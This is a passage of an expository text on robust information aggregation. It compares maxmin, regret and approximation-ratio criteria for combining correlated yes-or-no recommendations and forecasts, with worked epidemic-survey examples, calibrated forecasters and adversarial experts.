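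The official does better in the first game because the adversary has to respect the averages across all possible survey results. To make eight yeses misleading, the adversary must let other counts point the right way often enough to keep the average shares at 0.3 and 0.7. After the reports are in, the adversary can choose whichever allowed distribution makes the one count that occurred most misleading. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the two games lead to the same decisions if the set of distributions is *rectangular*, which means roughly that any beliefs the set allows after one observation can be combined with any beliefs it allows after another. The set here isn't rectangular because the known averages rule out some of these combinations.

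Levy and Razin, in *Combining Forecasts in the Presence of Ambiguity over Correlation Structures*, also let the decision maker consider correlations after seeing the forecasts, but avoid the collapse by limiting how strong the correlation can be. They assume that, for each state and each list of signals, the true probability is between 1/c and c times what independence would imply. The odds of state 1 can then be anywhere from 1/c² to c² times the odds under independence. If c = 2 and eight of eleven residents say yes, the odds under independence are 69 to 1 and the range is 17 to 277, so the official guesses state 1. With six yeses and five noes, the range is 0.6 to 9.3, which includes even odds, so a cautious official tosses a coin. This rule is right 88% of the time if the residents are independent.

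Under this approach, agreement can first make a cautious person less confident and then, as more forecasts agree, make her overconfident. Suppose c = 3 and an investor puts the odds of state 1, in which a risky asset pays off, at 7 to 3. She then learns that two others independently made the same forecast. Her worst-case odds are 12.7/9, or about 1.4 to 1, so she invests less than before. With three others they rise to 3.3 to 1, and with nine others to more than 500 to 1. Levy and Razin prove that, with a fixed c, enough forecasts lead everyone to act as if the forecasts were independent. They use this to explain overconfidence in the ratings of mortgage securities before 2008. They also quote the forecaster Nate Silver, who calculated that Hillary Clinton's chances in the 2016 US presidential election would have been 99.8% if polling errors in different states had been independent.

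This result comes from the limit on correlation. Any finite c rules out a fully shared signal, because a shared signal would make divided votes impossible, while independence gives each one some probability. Levy and Razin defend the limit as a description of practice, because the models that analysts use have few correlation parameters and historical data usually show moderate correlation. But an official who fears that everyone has read the same bulletin can't rely on the limit, because it excludes that case.

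de Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the choice between the two games depends on the decision. Choosing a rule in advance suits a guideline that an organisation will apply to many cases, and reasoning after the signals suits a single case in which they are already known. Yet even in a single epidemic, the way the residents' evidence overlaps does not change in response to their replies, which favours the first game. The difficulty is that the official has to keep to the plan. The random dictator rule requires a guess of 1 with probability 8/11 after eight yeses, and an official who reconsiders at that point, still fearing every possible correlation, will toss a coin instead. Doing so after every survey lowers the guarantee from 70% to 50%.

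## The smallest regret, with many agents and with few

The best guarantee in the running example is 70% because all the agents may share one signal, and even someone who knew they did would be right only 70% of the time. Using the survey well when it contains much more information therefore can't raise the guarantee above 70%.

Savage raised this complaint in 1951, when he called the maxmin criterion "ultrapessimistic", according to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). The book adds that a maxmin planner choosing between medical treatments would ignore the data from a clinical trial, whatever they were. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) gives a small example of the same problem. Someone with a prior of 1/2 sees one yes-or-no signal whose reliability could be anything from 50% (worthless) to 100% (perfect). The worst case is a worthless signal, so a maxmin reasoner ignores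 it and stays at 1/2. Someone who knew the reliability would hold a belief between 1/2 and 1 after a yes. Che and colleagues therefore recommend 3/4, which is never more than 1/4 away from the informed belief.

### Regret against the informed Bayesian

Their recommendation minimises the largest possible *regret*, the gap between what a person achieves and what a better-informed person would have achieved in the same situation. Arieli and colleagues apply this idea to the survey, with the informed Bayesian as the better-informed person. The regret of a rule is

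regret of f = the highest value, over all possible information structures, of (informed Bayesian's accuracy − accuracy of f)

The official wants the rule that makes this number smallest. The table shows the gap for eleven agents in the running example, under three of the possible correlations.

| Correlation | Informed Bayesian | Gap for the random dictator | Gap for majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
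| Conditionally independent | 92% | 0.22 | 0 |
| One shared signal | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Worst for majority rule | 100% | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The random dictator's regret is 0.30, because it is right 70% of the time however the signals are correlated, and the informed Bayesian can be right at most 100% of the time. Majority rule has a regret of 0.55. The case where all agents share one signal determined the best possible guarantee, but it doesn't affect regret, because any rule that follows unanimous votes is as accurate there as the informed Bayesian. One might expect some rule between the random dictator and majority rule to have a lower regret than either.

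The two criteria usually pick different options, although people sometimes confuse them, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns. *Econometrics For Decision Making* notes that they coincide in special cases, chiefly when the best achievable result is the same in all circumstances, but in the survey it varies from 70% to 100%.

Unknown correlation alone can make the maxmin policy differ from the one that minimizes regret. Arieli and colleagues give an example with two goods from the theory of selling. A buyer values each good at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller does not know how the two values are related. By a 2017 theorem of Carroll's, selling the goods separately guarantees the most revenue, here 2. But if the buyer always values one good at 1 and the other at 2, a seller who knew this would offer the pair for 3, so selling separately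 has a regret of 1. Offering only the pair, at a price of 3, earns just 1.5 if the two values are always equal. A seller who knew they were equal could earn only 2, so the regret of this policy is 0.5. The maxmin seller therefore sells the goods separately, but a seller who wants to limit regret does better to bundle them.

### The theorem for many agents

In the survey problem the two criteria lead to the same rule once the group is large enough. Arieli and colleagues prove that if a is at least 1/n and b is at most (n − 1)/n, the random dictator is the only anonymous rule with the smallest regret, and that this regret is

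1 − (1 − μ)(1 − a) − μb

which is the error rate of a single agent. The condition on a and b has a simple reading. In state 0 the official should expect at least one mistaken yes (na ≥ 1), and in state 1 at least one mistaken no (n(1 − b) ≥ 1). The running example meets it from four agents on, with a regret of 0.30. Agents with a = 0.4 and b = 0.9 rarely miss state 1, so the condition requires ten of them, and the regret is then 0.25. Agents who are right 99% of the time in both states meet it only in groups of 100 or more.

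The proof begins with an upper bound on regret. The informed Bayesian is right at most 100% of the time, so a rule's regret is at most 1 minus its guarantee, which the two envelopes of f determine. This bound is exact whenever the adversary can do the most damage to f without using any yes-share in both states, because the informed Bayesian can then always tell the state from the yes-share. The bound is exact for majority rule, for example, whose regret is 0.55.

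An upper bound shows that the random dictator's regret is at most 0.30. It is harder to show that no other rule has a smaller regret. For any rule f, the straight line from the first point of its graph, (0, f(0)), to the last, (1, f(1)), is itself an aggregation rule. To follow it, the official draws one agent at random and guesses 1 with probability f(1) if she said yes and f(0) if she said no. This rule uses only one agent's answer, so its accuracy is the same under every correlation.

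The adversary now looks for an information structure in which f is no more accurate than its line and the informed Bayesian is always right. In state 0, where guessing 1 is a mistake, the adversary wants yes-shares at which f is on or above the line, and in state 1, yes-shares at which f is on or below it. The two ends of the graph are on the line and can be used in either state, so it is enough to check f after exactly one yes and after exactly one no.

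| f after one yes | f after one no | Yes-shares in state 0 | Yes-shares in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on or below the line | on or above the line | 0 and (n − 1)/n | 1/n and 1 |
| above | on or above | 1/n and (n − 1)/n | 0 and 1 |
| on or below | below | 0 and 1 | 1/n and (n − 1)/n |
| above | below | 1/n and 1 | 0 and (n − 1)/n |

In every row the four shares are different, so anyone who knows the structure can infer the state from the yes-share. The condition on a and b ensures that a lies between the two shares for state 0 and b between the two for state 1. The adversary can therefore choose probabilities that give the right means, and the feasibility theorem allows any such pair of distributions. The regret of f is then at least 1 minus the accuracy of its line.

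State 1 is more likely than not when a randomly drawn agent says yes, and less likely than not when she says no. The official should therefore guess 1 when she says yes and 0 when she says no, so the best line is the diagonal f(ν) = ν, which is the random dictator rule.

Majority rule with eleven agents belongs in the first row. Suppose the adversary chooses the following structure. In state 0, ten agents say yes a third of the time, and none do otherwise. In state 1, a third of the time only one agent says yes, and otherwise all eleven do. Majority rule is then right 67% of the time, less often than the random dictator. The structure in the proof only has to limit a rule to the accuracy in its row, so it need not be the worst structure for that rule.

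Uniqueness follows by a small change to the structure. Suppose a rule starts at 0, ends at 1 and lies above the diagonal at some other share, such as 4/11. The adversary replaces one of the two shares for state 0 with 4/11 and adjusts the probabilities to keep the mean at a. The rule now guesses 1 in state 0 more often than the random dictator would, so its regret exceeds 0.30. A rule that lies below the diagonal somewhere fails in the same way in state 1. (If the reply slips carry names, always following the first resident on the register also has a regret of 0.30, so the uniqueness applies only to rules that use the count alone.)

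### More agents do not reduce the regret

Adding agents leaves the regret at 0.30. Each new agent gives the informed Bayesian another recommendation to use, but it also gives the adversary more patterns to choose from, and the accuracy the official can guarantee stays at 70%.

Che and colleagues study signals that are conditionally independent draws from one source of unknown quality, and measure regret by the distance between beliefs. Their smallest regret also stays above zero however many draws a person sees, because the adversary in their model brings the quality of the signals closer to worthless as the sample grows, at the rate 1/√n. The lead of yeses over noes then grows only as fast as the random variation in the count, so no number of draws is enough to determine the state. But if the true quality is fixed and even slightly better than worthless, a person using their robust rule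 eventually learns the state, though more slowly than someone who knew the quality. A person using the random dictator rule never learns it, even with fixed quality.

With a large group, independence, which most people would call the favourable case, is close to the worst case for the random dictator. The informed Bayesian makes almost no mistakes with 101 independent residents, so the gap is already 0.30 to four decimal places. By the theorem, every other anonymous rule has an even larger gap under some correlation.

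### Ratios, and more than two states

Computer scientists often prefer a third criterion, the *approximation ratio*, which divides the rule's accuracy by the informed Bayesian's instead of subtracting one from the other. The official then wants the rule with the highest worst-case ratio over all information structures. Under the same condition on a and b, Arieli and colleagues show that the random dictator is again the only best rule, with a ratio of (1 − μ)(1 − a) + μb, or 0.7 in the running example.

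The proof uses little more than the structures in the table above. The informed Bayesian is always right under them, so a rule's ratio equals its accuracy, and a rule with a regret of more than 0.30 has a ratio of less than 0.7. The random dictator is right 70% of the time, and its ratio is that accuracy divided by a number that is at most 1, so the ratio is at least 0.7.

The regret result also extends beyond two states, provided that the official still chooses between two actions. Let one action be a default worth 0 in every state, and let the other, optional action have a payoff that depends on the state. Suppose that illness may be falling, rising slowly or rising fast:

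| State | Prior | Payoff from measures | Residents who recommend them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.5 | −2 | 20% |
| Rising slowly | 0.3 | 1 | 50% |
| Rising fast | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |

An official who always knew the state would earn 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.1 on average. Following one random resident earns −0.2 + 0.15 + 0.64 = 0.59, so the random dictator's regret is 0.51. By the theorem, no rule has a smaller regret if all three percentages lie between 1/n and (n − 1)/n, which here requires at least five residents. The adversary uses the same method as before. It must use different yes-shares when measures do harm than when they help, but it can use the same ones in both rising states, because the informed Bayesian only needs to know whether to act.

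Arieli and colleagues leave open how regret behaves when the official has more than two actions. De Oliveira and colleagues found that with more than two actions, a rule with the best guarantee may combine several sources, so there is little reason to expect a single randomly chosen agent to be enough.

### Regret as a game

When the group is too small for the theorem, the adversary cannot always keep the yes-shares for the two states apart. Arieli and colleagues have a formula that covers every group size:

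smallest regret = the highest value, over all information structures x, of cav P\*(x) − P\*(x)

P\*(x) is the informed Bayesian's accuracy under the structure x, and cav P\* is its concave envelope, constructed as before but over the set of all structures.

The formula comes from treating the problem as a game in which the official picks a rule and the adversary picks a lottery over information structures. One side's loss is the other's gain, so the *minimax theorem* implies that the value is the same whichever side commits first. We can therefore suppose that the adversary announces the lottery and then secretly draws a structure from it. The official knows only the odds, so for the official the lottery is equivalent to its average structure, x, and the best achievable accuracy is P\*(x). The informed Bayesian learns which structure was drawn, so its expected accuracy is the average of P\*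 over the lottery. Among lotteries that average to x, the adversary can raise this average as far as cav P\*(x). The smallest regret is therefore the largest gap, over all x, between cav P\*(x) and P\*(x), which is the most accuracy the official could gain from being told which correlation is in force.

The running example with three agents illustrates the game, although the theorem does not apply to it because 0.3 is less than 1/3. The adversary uses two structures, and each fully reveals the state to someone who knows which one is in force.

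| Structure | Yeses in state 0 | Yeses in state 1 | Adversary's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none (10%) or one (90%) | two (90%) or three (10%) | 1/3 |
| B | none (55%) or two (45%) | one (45%) or three (55%) | 2/3 |

Under structure A a single yes means state 0, and under B it means state 1. Suppose A is in force with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. For an official who does not know which is in force, a single yes is uninformative because it has a probability of 0.3 in both state 0 (1/3 of 90%) and state 1 (2/3 of 45%). Two yeses are just as uninformative. Unanimous votes occur 40% of the time and are always right. In the other 60% of cases the official can only guess and is right half the time, so the overall accuracy is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. A Bayesian who knows the structure is always right, so the regret is 0.30, the same as with four or more agents.

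The random dictator is still a best rule here, but no longer the only one. An official who guesses 1 with probability 1/4 after one yes and 7/12 after two, instead of 1/3 and 2/3, also has a regret of 0.30. If the prior is even, the same kind of lottery works for any three or more agents who are equally reliable in both states, so the smallest regret in these cases is always a single agent's error rate. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

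### Two agents

With two agents, the only question is what to do when they disagree. Arieli and colleagues solve this case completely for an even prior. The best rule follows the agents when they agree and guesses 1 with some probability c when they disagree. The random dictator sets c = 1/2, which makes it the same as majority rule with ties broken by a fair coin flip.

Agents with a = 0.2 and b = 0.6 seldom say yes when the answer is no, but they miss many cases where it is yes. For these agents, the adversary's best lottery is between two structures. In each, the agents all get the same signal in one state and disagree as often as possible in the other.

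| Structure | State 0: no yes, one, two | State 1: no yes, one, two | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: opposed in state 0, shared in state 1 | 60%, 40%, 0% | 40%, 0%, 60% | 0.8 |
| D: shared in state 0, opposed in state 1 | 80%, 0%, 20% | 0%, 80%, 20% | 0.9 |
| Lottery with weight 2/3 on C and 1/3 on D | 67%, 27%, 7% | 27%, 27%, 47% | 0.7 |

In structure C a split proves that the state is 0, and in D it proves that the state is 1. The weights make a split equally likely in both states, so an official who does not know the structure learns nothing from it and can be right at most 70% of the time. The informed Bayesian is right with probability 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.833, so the smallest possible regret is 0.133.

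Let c be the probability that the rule guesses 1 after a split. The lottery does not determine c, because a split is uninformative under it and every response does equally well. But if the rule's regret were higher under one structure than the other, the adversary would do better to use that structure alone, so c must make the two regrets equal. Relative to the informed Bayesian, the rule loses 0.2c under C and 0.4(1 − c) under D. These are equal at c = 2/3, where both are 0.133. The random dictator, with c = 1/2, loses 0.1 under C and 0.2 under D, so its worst-case regret is 0.2.

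In this example, the guarantee is best at c = 1/2, the regret is smallest at c = 2/3, and the approximation ratio is best at c = 0.64. Raising c from 1/2 to 2/3 lowers the guaranteed accuracy from 70% to 66.7% and reduces the regret by 6.7 points. An official who cares about both can't tell from either criterion alone whether this change is worthwhile.

In the running example, a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, so the two structures are mirror images. The adversary gives them equal weight, the best c is 1/2, and the random dictator has the smallest regret, 0.15. This is half the smallest regret with three or more agents, because the informed Bayesian scores at most 85% with two such agents.

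Lopsided agents can pull c a long way from 1/2. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, a yes is rare and therefore strong evidence, and the best rule guesses 1 after a split 90% of the time. Its regret is 0.09, against 0.25 for the random dictator. Agents with a = 0.4 and b = 0.9 have the opposite bias, and for them a no counts for more:

| Agents (a = 0.4, b = 0.9) | Best response to a divided vote | Smallest regret | Random dictator's regret |
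|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | guess 1 with probability 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 3 | after one yes guess 0; after two, guess 1 with probability 1/6 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 10 or more | follow a random agent | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The entries for three agents are easy to check. The gap for a given rule is always largest at a structure that uses at most two yes-shares in each state, and with three agents there are only twelve such structures. The best rule for three agents is close to what an official would do if the agents were independent, which is to guess 1 only after three yeses. The regret rises with the size of the group, but not because the official becomes less accurate. Larger groups raise the informed Bayesian's score, and the official cannot safely match that gain.

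The full solution for two agents divides the possible values of a and b into eight regions, each with its own formula for c. The borders a = 1/2 and b = 1/2 matter because they affect how strongly the agents can disagree, since two agents who say yes more than half the time must sometimes both say yes. The other two borders, b = 2a and b = (1 + a)/2, mark the points at which a unanimous no or a unanimous yes begins to favour the wrong state in one of the adversary's two structures. The example with a = 0.2 and b = 0.6 lies on the last border. A preprint of the paper gives a formula for the neighbouring region that yields 1/3 here, which is the probability of guessing 0. Arieli and colleagues contrast this solution with the maxmin rule, which is the random dictator for all values of a and b.

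The random dictator also has the smallest regret when the official knows that two agents are conditionally independent but does not know how reliable they are. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) proves that no rule for this problem has a regret below 0.25, and that the random dictator, which follows the agents when they agree and tosses a coin when they disagree, has a regret of 0.25.

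### How much the agreement of three criteria is worth

The abstract of the paper's published version centres on the agreement of the three criteria for large groups, and Arieli and colleagues write that they know of no other setting in which one strategy is best by all of them. Critics of the regret criterion point out that its benchmark depends on the options available. Suppose policy A yields 6 in one state and 2 in the other, and policy B yields 3 and 4. A has the smaller maximum regret, 2 against 3. Adding a policy C that yields 0 and 7 raises A's maximum regret to 5 and leaves B's at 3, so the choice changes from A to B although nobody chooses C. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Chernoff objected to this in 1954, and Sen replied in 1993 that axioms requiring this kind of consistency are not a sound basis for judging a criterion without regard to context. An official with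 a large enough survey doesn't need to resolve this dispute, because maxmin and regret lead to the same rule.

With enough agents, the adversary can hold any rule to one agent's accuracy or less while the informed Bayesian is always right. Under those structures, the accuracy, the gap and the ratio all rank rules in the same order. All three measures therefore support the random dictator for the same reason, which is that the adversary can choose any correlation. An official who doubts that the correlation could be so bad has the same reason to doubt all three results.

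The benchmark is also very demanding in the cases where majority rule does worst. The informed Bayesian is always right in these cases because they know that five yeses out of eleven mean state 1 and six mean state 0. No official could have learned this from a few past epidemics, so it is hard to see how better judgement would have let an official match the Bayesian.

A modest limit on the adversary changes the result. Suppose the eleven residents in the running example either all see the same signal or have independent evidence, and the adversary may choose only how often each happens in each state. The worst case for both majority rule and the random dictator is a shared signal in one state and independent evidence in the other. The informed Bayesian is then right 99% of the time, majority rule 81% and the random dictator 70%, so regret is 0.18 for majority rule and 0.29 for the random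 dictator. If the signal must be shared equally often in both states, majority rule has no regret.

*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different model, where the agents' signals are conditionally independent but of unknown quality, and the agents sometimes give the answer they think less likely. Majority voting has the smallest regret if they do this often enough, and the threshold depends on the size of the group. Arieli and colleagues list as an open problem which mild limits on the adversary would make majority or supermajority rules better than the random dictator.

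## Partial knowledge, calibrated advice and hostile agents

An official usually knows something about how the residents' evidence overlaps. For example, the official may know that three of them live in different towns, or that all eleven read the same newspaper. Some such facts raise the 70% guarantee of the running example, and others leave it unchanged.

### Groups whose correlation the official knows

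Suppose the official knows that three of the eleven residents have conditionally independent evidence, but doesn't know how the other eight residents' evidence is related to theirs or to one another's. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that the official can treat the trio as one source, whose signal is the list of its three answers. By the best-source theorem, the official then gets the best guarantee by using only the best source. The trio's majority is right 78.4% of the time and each of the other residents 70%, so the official follows the trio's majority and ignores the other eight replies. The reply slips have to carry names, because a total would not show how the trio voted.

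The same method works for any groups that do not overlap, and the evidence inside a group can be correlated as long as the official knows how. De Oliveira and colleagues give the example of a doctor who understands how X-rays and MRI scans are related, but not how either relates to genetic sequencing. If the eleven residents form a group of five and a group of six, with independent evidence inside each, the best guarantee is 83.7%, and combining the two groups cannot raise it.

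Overlapping groups are harder to handle. A doctor may know how test 1 relates to test 2 and how test 2 relates to test 3, but not how 1 relates to 3. Because test 2 belongs to both groups, the three tests can't be replaced by a set of separate sources. The best-group rule can fail in such cases. Suppose an official knows that any two of three residents are conditionally independent, but not that all three are. Using one pair alone, the official is right 70% of the time, but the majority of the three is right at least 73% of the time under every correlation that fits these facts. With eleven residents and all 55 pairs conditionally independent, majority rule is right at least 77.5% of the time. De Oliveira and colleagues have no general solution for overlapping groups, and suggest studying the restrictions that causal diagrams imply.

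### A common origin

Advisers who agree often share a source, as when several financial consultants work from one dataset. But knowing that a shared source is the only cause of the correlation does not rule out any joint pattern of answers, as de Oliveira and colleagues show with a short construction. For any pattern, the common source can be the complete list of what every agent will see. Each agent then reads only her own line of the list, which reproduces the pattern with all the dependence coming from one source. For the pattern that does most harm to majority rule, the source could be a health register with one line per resident. During an outbreak, either five of the eleven lines or all of them would point to it.

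Knowing how the agents read their source is more useful. Majority rule is at least as accurate as a single agent if the agents read the same evidence independently and with equal skill, as in Dietrich and List's jury, and each is more likely than not to read it correctly.

### Independent experts of unknown reliability

The best rule sometimes doesn't depend on how reliable the agents are. If the prior is even, the residents' evidence is conditionally independent, and each resident is as reliable in state 1 as in state 0, majority rule is best for every accuracy above 50%. Choosing a rule becomes difficult when the prior is also unknown.

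Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, were the first to judge rules by their regret in such a setting. Their experts state probabilities instead of yes or no, and the aggregator sees only these probabilities. A forecast of x has a loss of (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it does not. Always forecasting 1/2 gives a loss of 1/4 without any experts, so a regret of 1/4 means that the experts were no help.

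With independent experts, the correct forecast depends only on their reports and the prior:

odds of state 1 = (product of the experts' odds) / (prior odds)ⁿ⁻¹

The division removes the extra copies of the prior that the experts' forecasts contain. Two forecasts of 0.7 therefore combine to 0.84 if the prior was 0.5, 0.7 if it was 0.7, and 0.38 if it was 0.9. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky propose guessing that the prior was the average of the two forecasts. This rule has a regret of 0.0260, and adjusting the guess slightly reduces it to 0.0250.

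They also prove that no rule has a regret below 0.0225. Suppose the prior is either 0.19 or 0.81, with equal probability. In the low case each expert reports either 0 or 0.5, and in the high case either 1 or 0.5. If both report 0.5, the correct forecast is 0.81 in the low case, because both experts have moved up from 0.19, and 0.19 in the high case, because both have moved down from 0.81. The aggregator cannot tell which case it is in, so its best forecast is 0.5. This happens about 24% of the time and adds a squared error of 0.31² each time, which gives the bound.

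Adding experts makes things worse. In a large group, three quarters of the forecasts would be 75% and the rest 25% if the state were 1 and the prior 0.5, but also if the state were 0 and the prior 0.7. An adversary can add further cases, each matching the last, until nearly every possible set of reports is ambiguous. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky prove that the smallest achievable regret approaches 1/4 as the group grows. The benchmark becomes almost perfect, since someone who knew the prior could infer the state from the same reports. So in a large crowd, knowing the prior, as the survey official does, helps more than any clever way of averaging.

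Restrictions other than independence are also useful. Suppose one of two experts knows everything the other knows and more, but the aggregator does not know which. Averaging the forecasts has a regret of 0.0625, and following the more extreme forecast has a regret of at least 0.071. The best rule has a regret of 0.0225. It weights each forecast x by 1/(x(1 − x)), which gives extreme forecasts more weight, or by the square root of this if the two forecasts are more than 0.4 apart. For closer forecasts, it is algebraically identical to the rule that guesses the prior from the average.

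*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) removes one more assumption about what the aggregator knows. The hidden state is one of two probabilities of an event, and the aggregator knows neither value. For example, pressure and humidity may determine only the chance of rain, not whether it will rain. The paper's rule adds the log odds of the two forecasts and multiplies the sum by 0.585, so two forecasts of 0.7 become 0.73. A multiplier of 1 would count the prior twice, but a lower one leaves some of the evidence unused. The table gives the smallest possible regret with two experts, or a range that contains it.

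| What the aggregator knows about the two experts | State is yes or no | State is an unknown chance |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionally independent | 0.0225 to 0.0226 | 0.0234 to 0.0255 |
| One knows all that the other knows | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The ranges in the top row do not overlap, so not knowing the two chances makes the problem strictly harder, though only slightly. Removing the restriction on correlation multiplies the regret by about ten because of the parity example, in which each expert always reports 0.5 although their signals together reveal the state. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (2018) reports that repeating the problem does not help in that case, and proposes an intermediate model in which the evidence is a fixed set of independent pieces and experts are correlated because some have seen the same pieces.

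*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) studies signals that are substitutes, meaning roughly that each one adds less the more the others have already revealed. This excludes the parity example, where the last signal provides all the information. Under a condition of this type, simple averaging is the best rule in the limit of many experts. For yes-or-no reports, averaging amounts to the random dictator rule, so excluding parity does not by itself justify majority rule.

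### A limit on the strength of the correlation

Levy and Razin's limit on correlation also helps an official who commits to a rule in advance. If no list of answers is more than c times as likely as it would be under independence, majority rule is wrong at most c times as often as it would be with independent residents. With eleven independent residents in the running example, majority rule is wrong 7.8% of the time, so with c = 2 it is right at least 84% of the time. It beats the random dictator for any c up to 3.8. With 31 residents, the error under independence is below 1%, and majority rule beats the random dictator for any c up to 30.

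The limit is stricter than these figures suggest. Suppose all eleven residents see one shared signal in 1% of epidemics and have separate evidence in the rest. In state 1, all eleven then say no about 0.3% of the time, whereas under independence they would do so about twice in a million times. Allowing for this requires a c of about 1,700, which makes the bound on the error useless. But such a rare shared signal barely affects majority rule, which is still right 92% of the time. The limit is therefore sufficient for majority rule to work well, but far from necessary.

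A limit on the average correlation between pairs suits large groups better. By Chebyshev's inequality, majority rule in a very large group beats the random dictator's 70% accuracy whenever this average is below about 0.057 in each state. The next table lists the restrictions for eleven residents who are each right 70% of the time, which is also the random dictator's accuracy in every row.

| What the official knows | Majority rule is right at least |
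|---|---|
| Nothing about the correlation | 45% |
| The residents have a common origin for their evidence | 45% |
| They all read the same evidence independently, with equal skill above 50% | 70% |
| Every pair is uncorrelated in each state | 77.5% |
| No list of answers is more than twice as likely as under independence | 84% |
| All are conditionally independent | 92% |

Each restriction that helps prevents the adversary from making a narrow majority of agents wrong most of the time. Knowing where the correlation comes from does this only if it also limits how often most of the agents are wrong together.

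### Calibrated advice

A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses. A forecaster who always reports the yearly average can be perfectly calibrated but useless. In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, Guo, Li and Mu (2026) study what a decision maker can do when all he knows about several forecasters is that each is calibrated.

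Their opening example has two forecasters and three equal stretches of days:

| Days | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Implied chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Expert 2 forecasts 2/3 only in the first third, so it must rain on two thirds of those days. Likewise, expert 1 forecasts 2/3 only in the last third, so it must rain on two thirds of those days too. Expert 1 forecasts 1/3 throughout the first two thirds, so it must rain on a third of those days. The rain in the first third already accounts for all of these, so none can fall in the middle third. Someone who predicts rain exactly when the experts differ is right on 7 days out of 9, while someone who follows either expert alone is right on 6.

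The extra information comes from how often each pair of forecasts occurs, which anyone can observe without learning whether it rained. The same reasoning can help the survey official. Suppose that over many epidemics, exactly seven of ten residents said yes in half of them and exactly three in the other half. If each resident's yes means a 70% chance of state 1 and each no a 30% chance, then seven yeses must always mean state 1.

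Often the history does not determine what a set of recommendations implies about the state. With eleven residents, the pattern that is worst for majority rule produces yes counts of 0, 5, 6 and 11. Six yeses always mean state 0 in that pattern, but the same frequencies are consistent with six yeses meaning state 1 five times out of six. Guo, Li and Mu define a benchmark, the highest payoff that a rule can guarantee under every interpretation that calibration allows. Calibration imposes only linear constraints, so a linear program can compute the benchmark. With perfect calibration, the benchmark is never below the payoff from the best single expert and never above that of a Bayesian who knows the whole information structure. In one of their examples, the Bayesian earns 1.667 a day and the benchmark is 1.643. Following the better of the two experts also yields 1.643, so in this example the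 joint pattern does not help someone who knows only that the experts are calibrated.

Guo and colleagues also show that a decision maker can approach the benchmark while the forecasts are still arriving, if each day's pair of forecasts is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Their algorithm estimates from past days how often each pair occurs, then solves the robust problem for that estimate. With perfect calibration, its total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of days, so the average daily shortfall goes to zero.

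If the forecasts can come in any order, no algorithm can do this. Suppose both experts forecast 1/2 throughout the first third of the period, and on each later day one of them still forecasts 1/2 while the other is certain. If the certain forecasts are all 0, calibration implies that it rained on every day of the first third, and if they are all 1, that it never rained then. The forecasts in the first third are the same in both cases, so any algorithm must act the same way in both, and in one of them it guesses wrong on at least a sixth of all the days, or 15 days out of 90.

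A decision maker who learns the state after each decision can eventually do nearly as well, on average, as the best rule that uses the full set of forecasts. But this can take many decisions. For a survey of eleven residents, with twelve possible counts, the paper's bound on the average shortfall drops below five percentage points only after about 6,700 epidemics. This kind of learning therefore suits frequent decisions, such as those based on daily weather forecasts, much better than rare ones, such as those made in pandemics.

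### Hostile agents

Every agent so far has reported truthfully. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) study a model in which k of the n agents are hostile, like bribed judges at a sports event. The hostile agents know the true state and everyone else's report, and can coordinate their answers. The others are truthful and symmetric, with known a and b and an unknown correlation. Regret is the gap to an informed Bayesian who sees only the truthful reports.

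The best rule discards the k lowest and k highest reports, which means k noes and k yeses if there are that many of each. It then follows one of the remaining reports at random. With eleven residents, one of them hostile, an official who hears eight yeses guesses 1 with probability 7/9. If the output is a probability and the penalty is the absolute error, the best rule averages the remaining reports instead.

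In the running example, this rule is right at least two thirds of the time, and the following case shows why no other rule guarantees more.

| State | Probability within the state | Truthful yeses out of ten | Hostile answer | Total yeses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 10 | no | 10 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | no | 1 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 9 | yes | 10 |

The truthful residents' average yes-shares are 0.7 and 0.3, as required, and their count always reveals the state. The hostile resident hides the state by saying yes when that count is 0 or 9, which makes the total 1 or 10. The official sees only totals of 1 and 10, and the better guess after either is right two thirds of the time. The trimmed rule is right at least this often under every other correlation. In state 1, for example, seven truthful residents say yes on average, so even if the hostile one says no, the rule guesses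 1 with probability at least (7 − 1)/9, or two thirds, on average.

The regret depends on the share γ of hostile agents, not on the size of the group. It equals a single truthful agent's error rate times (1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ). With an even prior, the rule is optimal while γ is at most (b − a)/(1 + b − a), which is 2/7 in the running example. At that limit it is no better than a coin toss. Four hostile residents among eleven exceed the limit, so the best rule ignores the survey and always makes the same guess. The limit is lower when truthful agents are less informative, because the shares of them who say yes in the two states are closer together and fewer hostile agents can hide the difference.

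The rule also requires a value for k. If one resident is hostile, the regret is 0.333 when the official allows for one, 0.364 when the official allows for none, and 0.375 when the official allows for two. Guo and Kong find that the loss grows roughly in proportion to the error in k.

Hostility alone is not a reason to give up majority rule. The middle column below assumes the worst-case correlation. The last column assumes that truthful residents are conditionally independent and hostile ones always give the wrong answer.

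| Hostile residents among eleven | Trimmed random rule, worst case | Majority rule, truthful residents independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 92% |
| 1 | 67% | 85% |
| 2 | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 52% | 55% |

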